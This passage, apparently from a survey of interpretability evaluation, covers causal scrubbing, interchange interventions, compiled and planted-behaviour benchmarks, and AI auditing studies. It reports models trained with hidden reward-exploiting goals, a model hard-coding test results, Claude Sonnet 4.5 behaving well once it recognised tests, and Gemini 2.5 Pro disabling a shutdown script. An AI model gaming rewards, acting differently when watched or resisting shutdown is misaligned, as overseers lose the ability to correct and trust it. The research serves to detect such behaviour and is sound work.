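2. For each part that the hypothesis treats as important, pick another input for which the hypothesis gives that part the same value.
3. Compute the part's activation for that input, replacing the parts that feed into it in the same way, and so on back to the prompt.
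4. Give every part that the hypothesis treats as unimportant its activation from a random input.
5. Run the rest of the model on these activations, record the loss, and average over many reference inputs.

The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

In one of the two case studies, a small transformer checked whether a string of parentheses was balanced. L_random was the loss with shuffled labels. A hypothesis about how the model compares the counts of opening and closing parentheses recovered 88% of its performance, and one about how it tracks nesting depth recovered 84%. The combined hypothesis recovered only 72%, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and has more chances to be wrong. A vague hypothesis can therefore score higher than a detailed one that explains more.

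The other case study tested the familiar two-step account of how attention heads copy repeated text. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35%. It recovered 86% after Redwood Research let the heads match three consecutive tokens and added further pathways. Because the test used ordinary text, the hypothesis also had to explain how the model decides when to copy, so the 35% score doesn't mean that the account of copying is mostly false.

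These percentages are hard to interpret. In a later comment on the post, one of the researchers regretted having thought they knew what the scores meant, and could not tell whether a low score meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions.

### Wrong hypotheses that survive scrubbing

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings are known. For a program that adds four numbers in a particular order, the correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, and hypotheses with more of the order wrong had higher losses. So causal scrubbing can detect some errors in an algorithm's proposed steps even when those steps give the right total.

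This test can't detect an error in the proposed algorithm if the error doesn't change which swaps are allowed. For example, all prompts about Texas cities share both a state and a capital, so the hypotheses "this part holds the state" and "this part holds the capital" allow exactly the same swaps and get the same score. The same happens with any two features that always occur together in the data.

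Errors can also cancel out. In one example, a program should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis treats it as unimportant. Scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Real last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Either | The same number | 50% | 2 |

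The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance even though it leaves out a number that the program uses. The loss on individual inputs would reveal the mistake. Increases and decreases in error can cancel out only if the original program makes errors, as most language models do.

Redwood Research describes a related problem with parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing removes their effect, and the resulting gain can offset performance lost elsewhere. The method also needs another input in the data set with the same value for a variable, or there is nothing to swap in. Exact matches may be rare for a continuous variable, and the basic method doesn't accept near matches.

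### Checking each step against the explanation

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both judge an explanation by the model's output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, add direct checks of the intermediate values. They divide the model and the explanation into the same number of steps. One translator turns the model's activations into the explanation's values, such as "Texas", and another turns those values back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

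- Prefix equivalence: when the model and the explanation both run from the start to a given step, their values at that step match.
- Component equivalence: when one step of the explanation receives the model's own translated values, its result matches the model's next value.
- Prefix replaceability: when the explanation replaces all of the model's steps up to a given point, the model's final answer stays the same.
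- Component replaceability: when the explanation replaces only one step, the final answer stays the same.

Each axiom may fail on only a small share of inputs, ε, which researchers can estimate from a test set. The checks that run from the start matter because errors accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 50%. Two further axioms require that the explanation could be compiled back into a network like the original, but Palumbo and colleagues leave these for future work.

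The main case study is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. In this problem, a formula is a list of conditions such as "x₀ or not x₁", each satisfied if at least one of its two parts is true. The model has to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. The formulas had ten conditions and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible assignments. The model was right 99.76% of the time.

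Palumbo and colleagues concluded from the attention patterns that the first layer brings together the two parts of each condition. In the second layer, 34 neurons test assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments, any of which should activate the neuron. The other, a decision tree, can also include exceptions, such as "satisfied by this assignment but not by that one".

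| Share of formulas on which | Gathering conditions | Trying assignments, simple | Trying assignments, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values differ | Under 0.01% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer changes | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple descriptions preserve the final answer better but are much worse at predicting which neurons are active. A test based only on outputs would have favoured the less accurate account of the neurons. The 18.2% and 30.9% figures make the descriptions look worse than they are, because a formula counts as a mismatch if the description is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons.

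The low error rates for the final answer also depend on a boost in the translation back into activations, which sets active neurons to 2 even though any value above 0.5 counts as active. Without the boost, the final answer changed on 13.5% of formulas with the simple descriptions and 24.9% with the trees. The explanation captures the second layer's logic better than the strength of its signals.

Replacing 1% of the gathered conditions with random ones shows why checks from the start are necessary. The results of the single-step checks on later steps did not change, but the error in the final answer, checked from the start, rose from 1.3% to about 3.2%.

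In a second case study, on a model that adds numbers modulo 113, the result depended on how Palumbo and colleagues defined a match. An earlier explanation of the model passed almost perfectly when they counted intermediate values with the same later effects as equal. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the internal values never matched.

The axioms can catch some errors that swapping misses. Suppose a unit holds 1/x, but the explanation labels it as x. Inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the false explanation passes both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. It fails the axioms if the translators must be linear, because no linear function maps 1/x to x over a range of values. But if the translators can be any function, one of them can compute the reciprocal, and the false explanation satisfies the axioms too.

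### Mappings that do the work themselves

Researchers need some freedom in the mapping because models often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching-pairs task, no sets of neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but a rotation of the activations revealed them. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits it with making interchange interventions practical on large language models. The method rotates the base and source activations, swaps a few coordinates, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the model gives the answers the algorithm predicts, so the mapping has been trained to pass the test.

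Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for its task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations, so it loses no information;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
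- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The first two assumptions let a sufficiently flexible mapping identify the exact prompt from its activation. The mapping can then compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and the third assumption guarantees that some activation makes the model give that answer. In the Dallas example, such a mapping could identify the Dallas and Oakland prompts, compute "Sacramento" and write in an activation that produces it, even if the model has no representation of states.

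Their experiments suggest that training can find such mappings. For the Mary-and-John task, they proposed an algorithm that checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible non-linear mapping, IIA was 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear mappings scored nearly 100% only on the fully trained model.

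Not every alignment worked. On the matching-pairs task, an algorithm that copies the first item stayed at chance, about 50%, even with the non-linear mapping. Sutter and colleagues think the mapping was too small. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new data.

The main reply is based on that gap. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names outside its training data, IIA was low. The mapping had apparently learned how to handle particular names, not how the model compares them. For the Dallas algorithm, a researcher could likewise train the mapping on some states and test it on others.

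Geiger and colleagues make a more general version of this reply. They say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted mappings, and that the class should depend on what helps people predict and generalise. They connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because someone can always match its states to the computation's steps.

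Most researchers permit only linear mappings. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. Permitting only linear mappings is a reasonable default, but it assumes that the model represents variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues find linear mappings more convincing but say they can't formally justify the preference. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

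A mapping that learns a general rule will also work on new inputs, so testing on them is not a complete safeguard. A control with random weights is therefore still useful.

### Misleading directions

A linear mapping can also mislead in a simpler way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes an illusion that arises when researchers swap activations along a single direction. The direction can combine a part that tracks the variable but doesn't affect the output and a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays constant.

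Suppose an activation contains two numbers, u and v. On normal prompts, u is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer uses it. On the same prompts v is always 0, but a later layer would produce "Sacramento" if v became negative. The model gets "Austin" in some other way. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps values from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt.

| Swapped from Oakland | u | v | Answer |
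|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | Austin |
| u | −1 | 0 | Austin |
| v | 1 | 0 | Austin |
| The direction halfway between u and v | 0 | −1 | Sacramento |

Along the halfway direction, the Dallas activation measures 0.71 and the Oakland activation measures −0.71. Replacing 0.71 with −0.71 lowers both u and v by 1. The swap then produces the predicted output and a perfect IIA score, although the model never uses either number to find the capital. Distributed alignment search could easily find this direction, because it optimizes for swaps that succeed. Using more dimensions doesn't remove the problem, because adding nearly constant directions to a misleading one gives a larger misleading subspace.

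Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but say the examples have moved the field forward.

The objection to the definition is reasonable, because almost any direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they use. Finding such a split therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. But the halfway direction would still be a wrong explanation of how the model finds Austin, and we can tell because v becomes −1, a value it never has on a real prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that swaps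 often produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. Some are harmless, but others switch on pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can therefore check whether the altered activation stays within its normal range. They can also swap the whole activation, which in this example leaves the answer at "Austin".

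## Tests on models with known mechanisms and on practical tasks

We could tell that the halfway direction was misleading because we had made up the network and knew which numbers its later layers used. Researchers can do the same on a larger scale by building a model around a chosen mechanism and checking whether a method finds it. When the mechanism is unknown, they can still measure whether the method helps with a practical task, such as discovering that a model has a hidden goal.

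### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The code is in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. For example, this program calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x":

1. is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
2. so_far = the positions up to and including this one
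3. share = the average of is_x over so_far

| Token | x | a | x | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. A step that works on one position at a time becomes an MLP, and a step that selects positions and averages over them becomes an attention head. Tracr then arranges these parts in layers so that each value is computed before another part uses it. Here, the first layer's MLP writes is_x, and a head in the second layer averages it over every position so far by attending to them equally. Because Tracr sets the weights directly instead of training them, researchers know the whole circuit, from the tokens through the MLP and the head to the output.

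Even the correct circuit for a compiled model depends on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found. Compiled models also differ from trained ones in giving every variable separate coordinates. They therefore have no superposition and can't be used to test whether a method separates overlapping features. *Tracr* acknowledges that its models have limited realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

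### Training a model to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise: 86 small transformers that get their weights from training but have to follow a circuit chosen in advance, usually one produced by Tracr. The method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), turns the swap test from causal abstraction into a training objective. It minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

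loss = L_answer + L_swap + L_outside

- L_answer is the error on ordinary inputs.
- L_swap is the error after a swap inside the circuit, measured against what the algorithm predicts.
- L_outside is the error after a swap outside the circuit, which should change nothing.

Suppose the base input is "x a x c" and the source is "x x x c". If the part that holds is_x takes its values from the source, the model should output 0.75 at the last position. If any part outside the circuit is swapped instead, the model should still output 0.5.

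An earlier version of the method had no L_outside, so parts outside the circuit could influence the answer. In *InterpBench*'s tests, the earlier version failed to produce models that correctly implement Tracr's circuits, but SIIT succeeded.

SIIT determines which part of the model holds each variable, but how that part encodes the variable is learned during training. InterpBench therefore provides ground truth for circuits but not for individual features. SynthSAEBench provides known features but no model that uses them.

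On InterpBench, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. ACDC's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP-IG, which needs far less computation.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), includes known circuits as one part of a broader comparison of methods on four tasks and five models. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm.

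In the circuit track, a method submits circuits of many sizes. If F(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, the two main scores are

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR is the average faithfulness across sizes, and CMD is the average distance from a perfect match. If F is 0.6 for half of the sizes and 1.4 for the other half, CPR is 1, which looks perfect, but CMD is 0.4.

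In the variable track, a method submits a location in the model and a way of translating the activation there into features. MIB then tests the feature that supposedly holds the variable with interchange interventions. Only one of the benchmark's parts has a known circuit:

| Part of MIB | What researchers know in advance | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit track, InterpBench model | The circuit | Whether its connections rank above the others |
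| Circuit track, four ordinary language models | The task | Faithfulness at many sizes |
| Variable track | The task and a proposed algorithm | Whether swaps have the predicted effect |

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, and SAE features did no better there than the raw entries of the activation. The comparison for variables isn't quite even, because distributed alignment search trains on swaps like those in the test, while an SAE learns its dictionary with no information about the task. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that SAE features would line up with a model's variables by themselves.

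A competition later in 2025 used MIB to compare new methods. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the best new approaches to finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. In the variable track, non-linear mappings improved results substantially. Those improvements are hard to interpret because, as Sutter and colleagues showed, a flexible mapping can do part of the computation itself.

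### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Researchers can also create a "model organism" by training a behaviour into a full-sized language model, then ask other people or AI agents to discover the behaviour.

Researchers know which behaviour they planted, but usually not its mechanism. If they fine-tune a model to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, it might learn to react to the names of countries or to adopt the persona of a partisan adviser. An auditor who reports a secret loyalty to Russia is right in both cases. But if the auditor proposes a circuit to explain how the loyalty works, researchers have no known mechanism to check it against.

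*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues identified a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward. The teams' tools included SAEs. Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the audit. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or fictional documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The first used only examples of good denials, and the stricter one, KTO, also penalised confessions. The combinations gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

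With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tools didn't use the model's internals. The best one, which had a second model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or change activations.

| Behaviour taught by | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
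| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Each row covers only 14 behaviours, so the small drops may be due to chance. The one clearly harmful tool was steering the target toward honesty, which cut overall success to 22.3% because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

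SAEs gave little benefit on average, but they helped with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Success on that model rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 after the SAE showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the tools that only prompt the model reached 15 in 16. The team had tuned its tools on this model and 11 others, so it isn't an independent test.

A failed audit doesn't show that the tool's output was wrong. In an audit of a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more experienced auditor might have recognised those features as a clue.

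More recent tools have done better on particular models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool beat the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap report that plain neurons also help an auditor find planted behaviours. Part of their approach compares each neuron before and after the fine-tuning that planted the behaviour, which requires a copy of the earlier model.

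### Whether success carries over to ordinary models

A method's success on a built model is evidence about an ordinary model only if the two share the properties that the success depended on. For circuit discovery, these may include how much features overlap and how many backup routes exist. Each InterpBench model has a single small circuit, and SIIT penalises any influence from outside it, so the models should have few of the backups that complicate ablation in GPT-2. Faithfulness scores misranked fewer circuits on InterpBench than on ordinary models, which also suggests that InterpBench is an easier test.

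*InterpBench* gives more weight to a method's failures than to its successes, arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit in such simple models won't give faithful results on the most advanced ones. This is a sensible first test, although a method could also fail because of some peculiarity in how researchers built the model.

There is direct evidence that the way researchers build a model with a planted behaviour matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools, which in the main tests compared each model's activations with the original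 model's.

The tools' success varied greatly between versions of a model with the same quirk. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. When Szablewski and colleagues instead worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, it was often harder for the tools to detect. It was generally much harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. No other pattern held across quirks, tools and models. An audit score on one model organism may therefore depend as much on the training recipe as on the tool.

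Poorly made model organisms can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models, each trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. On a test of general chat, these models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model. Wang and colleagues retrained them to follow the same rules using DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and this did less damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, which translates activations directly into output words, tended to improve at helping an agent work out the rule.

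They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. This could be consistent with the finding that more realistic training hides a quirk if narrow training leaves an obvious trace while general damage makes activations harder to read.

As a remedy, they propose blending the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

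W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

A q of 1 keeps the behaviour at full strength and a q of 0 removes it. Values in between weaken the behaviour but keep the model closer to the original in its general abilities and style. This similarity doesn't guarantee that the planted behaviour works the way a naturally learned one would.

### Testing the same tools on natural behaviours

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model.

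They made claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour" from thousands of such experiments. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also use SAEs, natural-language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours.

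None of them improved the predictions. This was true for both models studied and for agents from three AI companies, and better prompts for the tools didn't help.

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that planted behaviours leave an unusual sign. A model trained to keep a word secret may have that word active internally when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can simply look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

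This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that weren't planted, but the two kinds of test differ in more than the origin of the behaviour. In an audit, the agent has to come up with the right hypothesis, whereas here it was given one to judge. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded activation patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent is supposed to predict. All three tools describe activations without tracing how one feature influences another, so the result is weak evidence about attribution graphs, which are meant to trace those influences.

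### Judging methods by practical results

Success on models built with known mechanisms may not transfer to other models, so researchers can also test methods on the problems they want to solve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They recommend choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and developing a complicated one only if those fail.

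Their main example is their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, they judged SAEs by how accurately a sparse code could reconstruct activations. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a given improvement would allow anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

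Simple methods have sometimes been enough for important problems. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because it had learned to recognise tests. Researchers computed a steering vector, a direction in the activations that separates prompts about testing from other prompts, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

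In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. Nanda and colleagues investigated this without needing access to the model's internals. They read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

A simple baseline can also show that a sophisticated tool adds less than it seems to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how their autoencoder helped explain, for example, why a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was faulty training data that paired translated prompts with answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in four such published cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The causes were already public, so this comparison may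 understate what the tool adds. Running the baseline before the cause is known would avoid this problem.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It originally aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Unlike Google DeepMind, Lindsey attributes the change less to disappointing methods than to urgent need, because the team has had to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. If this continues, reading a model's written reasoning will become a weaker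 baseline than it was in the Gemini case.

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* rejects the change of direction, arguing that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important scientific discoveries, whose uses are rarely clear in advance. Another reader replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious work by its practical results too, but they don't ask anyone to abandon it.

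### Useful tools with false explanations

A method can solve a task even if the explanation behind it is wrong. An online post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers who keep only the methods that beat a baseline will select for performance and may never find out why the methods work.

In unlearning, for example, developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and measure success by how many test questions the model then gets wrong. The methods work by that measure, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the ones they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only wanted to lower the test score wouldn't need to know whether the knowledge was hidden or gone, but someone who planned to publish the model's weights would, because other people might recover hidden knowledge.

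The steering result is less certain for a similar reason. Subtracting the vector may have stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising the test, or it may have worsened the model's behaviour in some other way. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work. They also report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. Either those vectors suppressed only the mention of a test, or recognising the test wasn't the whole reason for the model's good behaviour.

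Nanda and colleagues answer part of the objection by allowing tasks that test understanding. A researcher can use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or to design an input that fools the model. A false explanation can pass one test by luck or because it was chosen to fit, but it is less likely to pass many different kinds of tests. In the unlearning example, if the knowledge is gone, no prompt or change to the activations should bring the answers back, and a test score can't confirm that.

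They also warn that a method can become too well adapted to its test. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss lies that the model doesn't announce.

Practical tests are hardest to run where people most need interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers already use interpretability tools to look for things a model doesn't say, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 and checked them with independent methods. Using several methods is better than relying on one, but no later event reveals whether the model had the suspicion, so nobody can measure how often such findings are right.

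## Finding which stage caused a wrong explanation

Suppose an explanation predicts that suppressing certain features will change a model's answer, but the answer stays the same. The dictionary may lack the right features, the attribution method may have misjudged the influence of the suppressed features, or the labels may misdescribe them. A researcher needs to know which, because retraining the dictionary, for example, won't help if only the labels are wrong.

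### Replacing one stage at a time

The general method is to replace one stage with the best available reference, leave the other two unchanged, and see whether the final explanations improve.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used this method on an image-captioning system. One component listed the objects and actions in an image, a language model turned the list into possible captions, and a third component chose the best caption. Crowdworkers corrected the output of one component, and the rest of the system then ran as usual.

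| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word list | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the word list to matter more than the choice of caption. Some corrections made captions worse. For example, the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer". After workers fixed the list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead.

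Interpretability researchers can't copy this procedure exactly, because it depends on people being able to read and correct what each component produces. Anyone can delete "computer" from a list of words, but nobody can look at the hundreds of features active on a token and write down the ones that should have been there. The available references are less reliable:

| Stage | Best available reference | Main weakness |
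|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Another dictionary, or synthetic data with known features | The other dictionary may be wrong too, and synthetic data has no language model behind it |
| Attribution | Measured effects of interventions on the real model | The effects depend on the replacement value, and measuring all of them costs too much |
| Labelling | Labels from experts, or labels that several explainers agree on | People and models can misread a feature |

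Extraction has the weakest reference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that retrained SAEs share only about 30% of their features. Most features that appeared in just one SAE had low or average label scores, but some scored well, so any single dictionary can lack features that people would find meaningful. If an explanation changes when a researcher swaps dictionaries, the change alone doesn't show which dictionary was right. Models compiled with Tracr provide a reference for all three stages, but their variables never overlap, which makes extraction much easier than in a trained model.

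The researcher also cannot hold the later stages completely fixed. A new dictionary has new features, so the old attributions and labels no longer apply. The researcher can only rerun the same procedures, and the result then depends partly on how well the old labelling procedure works on the new features.

### Why the gains don't add up

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher uses a set of explanations to predict the results of 100 interventions, with an accuracy of 0.60. Better labels alone raise the accuracy to 0.70, better features alone raise it to 0.65, and both together raise it to 0.85.

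The separate gains are 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.15, but the combined gain is 0.25. The difference is the interaction between the two repairs:

0.85 − 0.70 − 0.65 + 0.60 = 0.10

Some explanations evidently needed both a better dictionary and a better label. For example, a label that names only one topic can't describe a feature that responds to both Texas and cooking. A better dictionary could separate the two, but the prediction may still fail if the new Texas feature gets the label "place names", which is too broad.

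The credit for each repair therefore depends on which one the researcher makes first:

| Order | Credit to labels | Credit to features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, then features | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Features, then labels | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Whichever stage is improved second would look like the bigger problem, so someone who improved the labels first would blame the features, and vice versa. The arithmetic is correct in either order. A team that can make only one repair should compare the gains from each repair alone, and would choose better labels.

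The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies them to AI agents by swapping modules for planning, reasoning and other tasks in every possible combination. Three stages would need eight combinations. Shapley values divide the credit without favouring an order, but they don't show how the repairs interact. Labels and features would get the same values, 0.15 and 0.10, if each repair always added that much regardless of the other. It is therefore better to report the accuracy of every combination as well.

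Interactions also make it risky to choose repairs one at a time. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent and reports 183 violations of diminishing returns, the rule that an addition helps less when more components are already in place. The invented example breaks the same rule, since better labels add 0.10 on their own but 0.20 after the features improve. Interactions can also be small. In the captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting everything gained 29.1.

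When replacing a stage's output changes nothing, the result is especially hard to interpret. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, studied a software agent that manages a portfolio in a simulated market. One component estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and the next uses that estimate to generate scenarios. The estimates were poor, yet replacing them with the true state changed the agent's risk-adjusted return by only 0.041 (± 0.153). The scenario generator kept only 29% of the real difference between rising markets and crises, so even a perfect estimate would have had little effect. Replacing the generator's scenarios with clean historical data did help.

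Alzahrani therefore treats a null result as inconclusive whenever a later component could hide the benefit. The agent contains no language model, but the same reasoning applies to interpretability. A better dictionary may produce no improvement because the labelling procedure gives its features the same vague labels as before.

### Separating bad features from bad labels

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) judged features without using labels. In their test, a person sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from a small model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time on about one in seven.

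If people can find the odd one out but the feature's label scores badly, the label is probably at fault. If they can't find it, a new label is unlikely to help. But passing this test doesn't show that the model uses the feature. A "dog" feature that ignores golden retrievers would pass easily, because all the texts that activate it are about dogs.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) keeps the label unchanged and compares several scores to see what kind of fault the label has. The scores are clarity, purity, responsiveness and an intervention-based score. Responsiveness is high if ordinary texts that fit the label activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't.

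The "rather than" feature shows why one score isn't enough. It is active on 10 of 1,000 passages, but its label, "comparison", fits 100. Now suppose another feature is active on the same 10 passages and equally active on 10 recipes, and its label is "rather than". Applied to all 1,000 passages, with ties counted as half for responsiveness, the scores would be:

| Fault | Responsiveness | Purity |
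|---|---|---|
| Good feature, label too broad | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Feature with two meanings, label gives one | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Neither feature has high purity, but they differ in responsiveness. Most passages that fit "comparison" leave the first feature inactive, while every passage that fits "rather than" activates the second. Clarity can reveal faults that responsiveness and purity miss. Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt". The feature scored well on the other two measures, but texts written from the label didn't activate it strongly.

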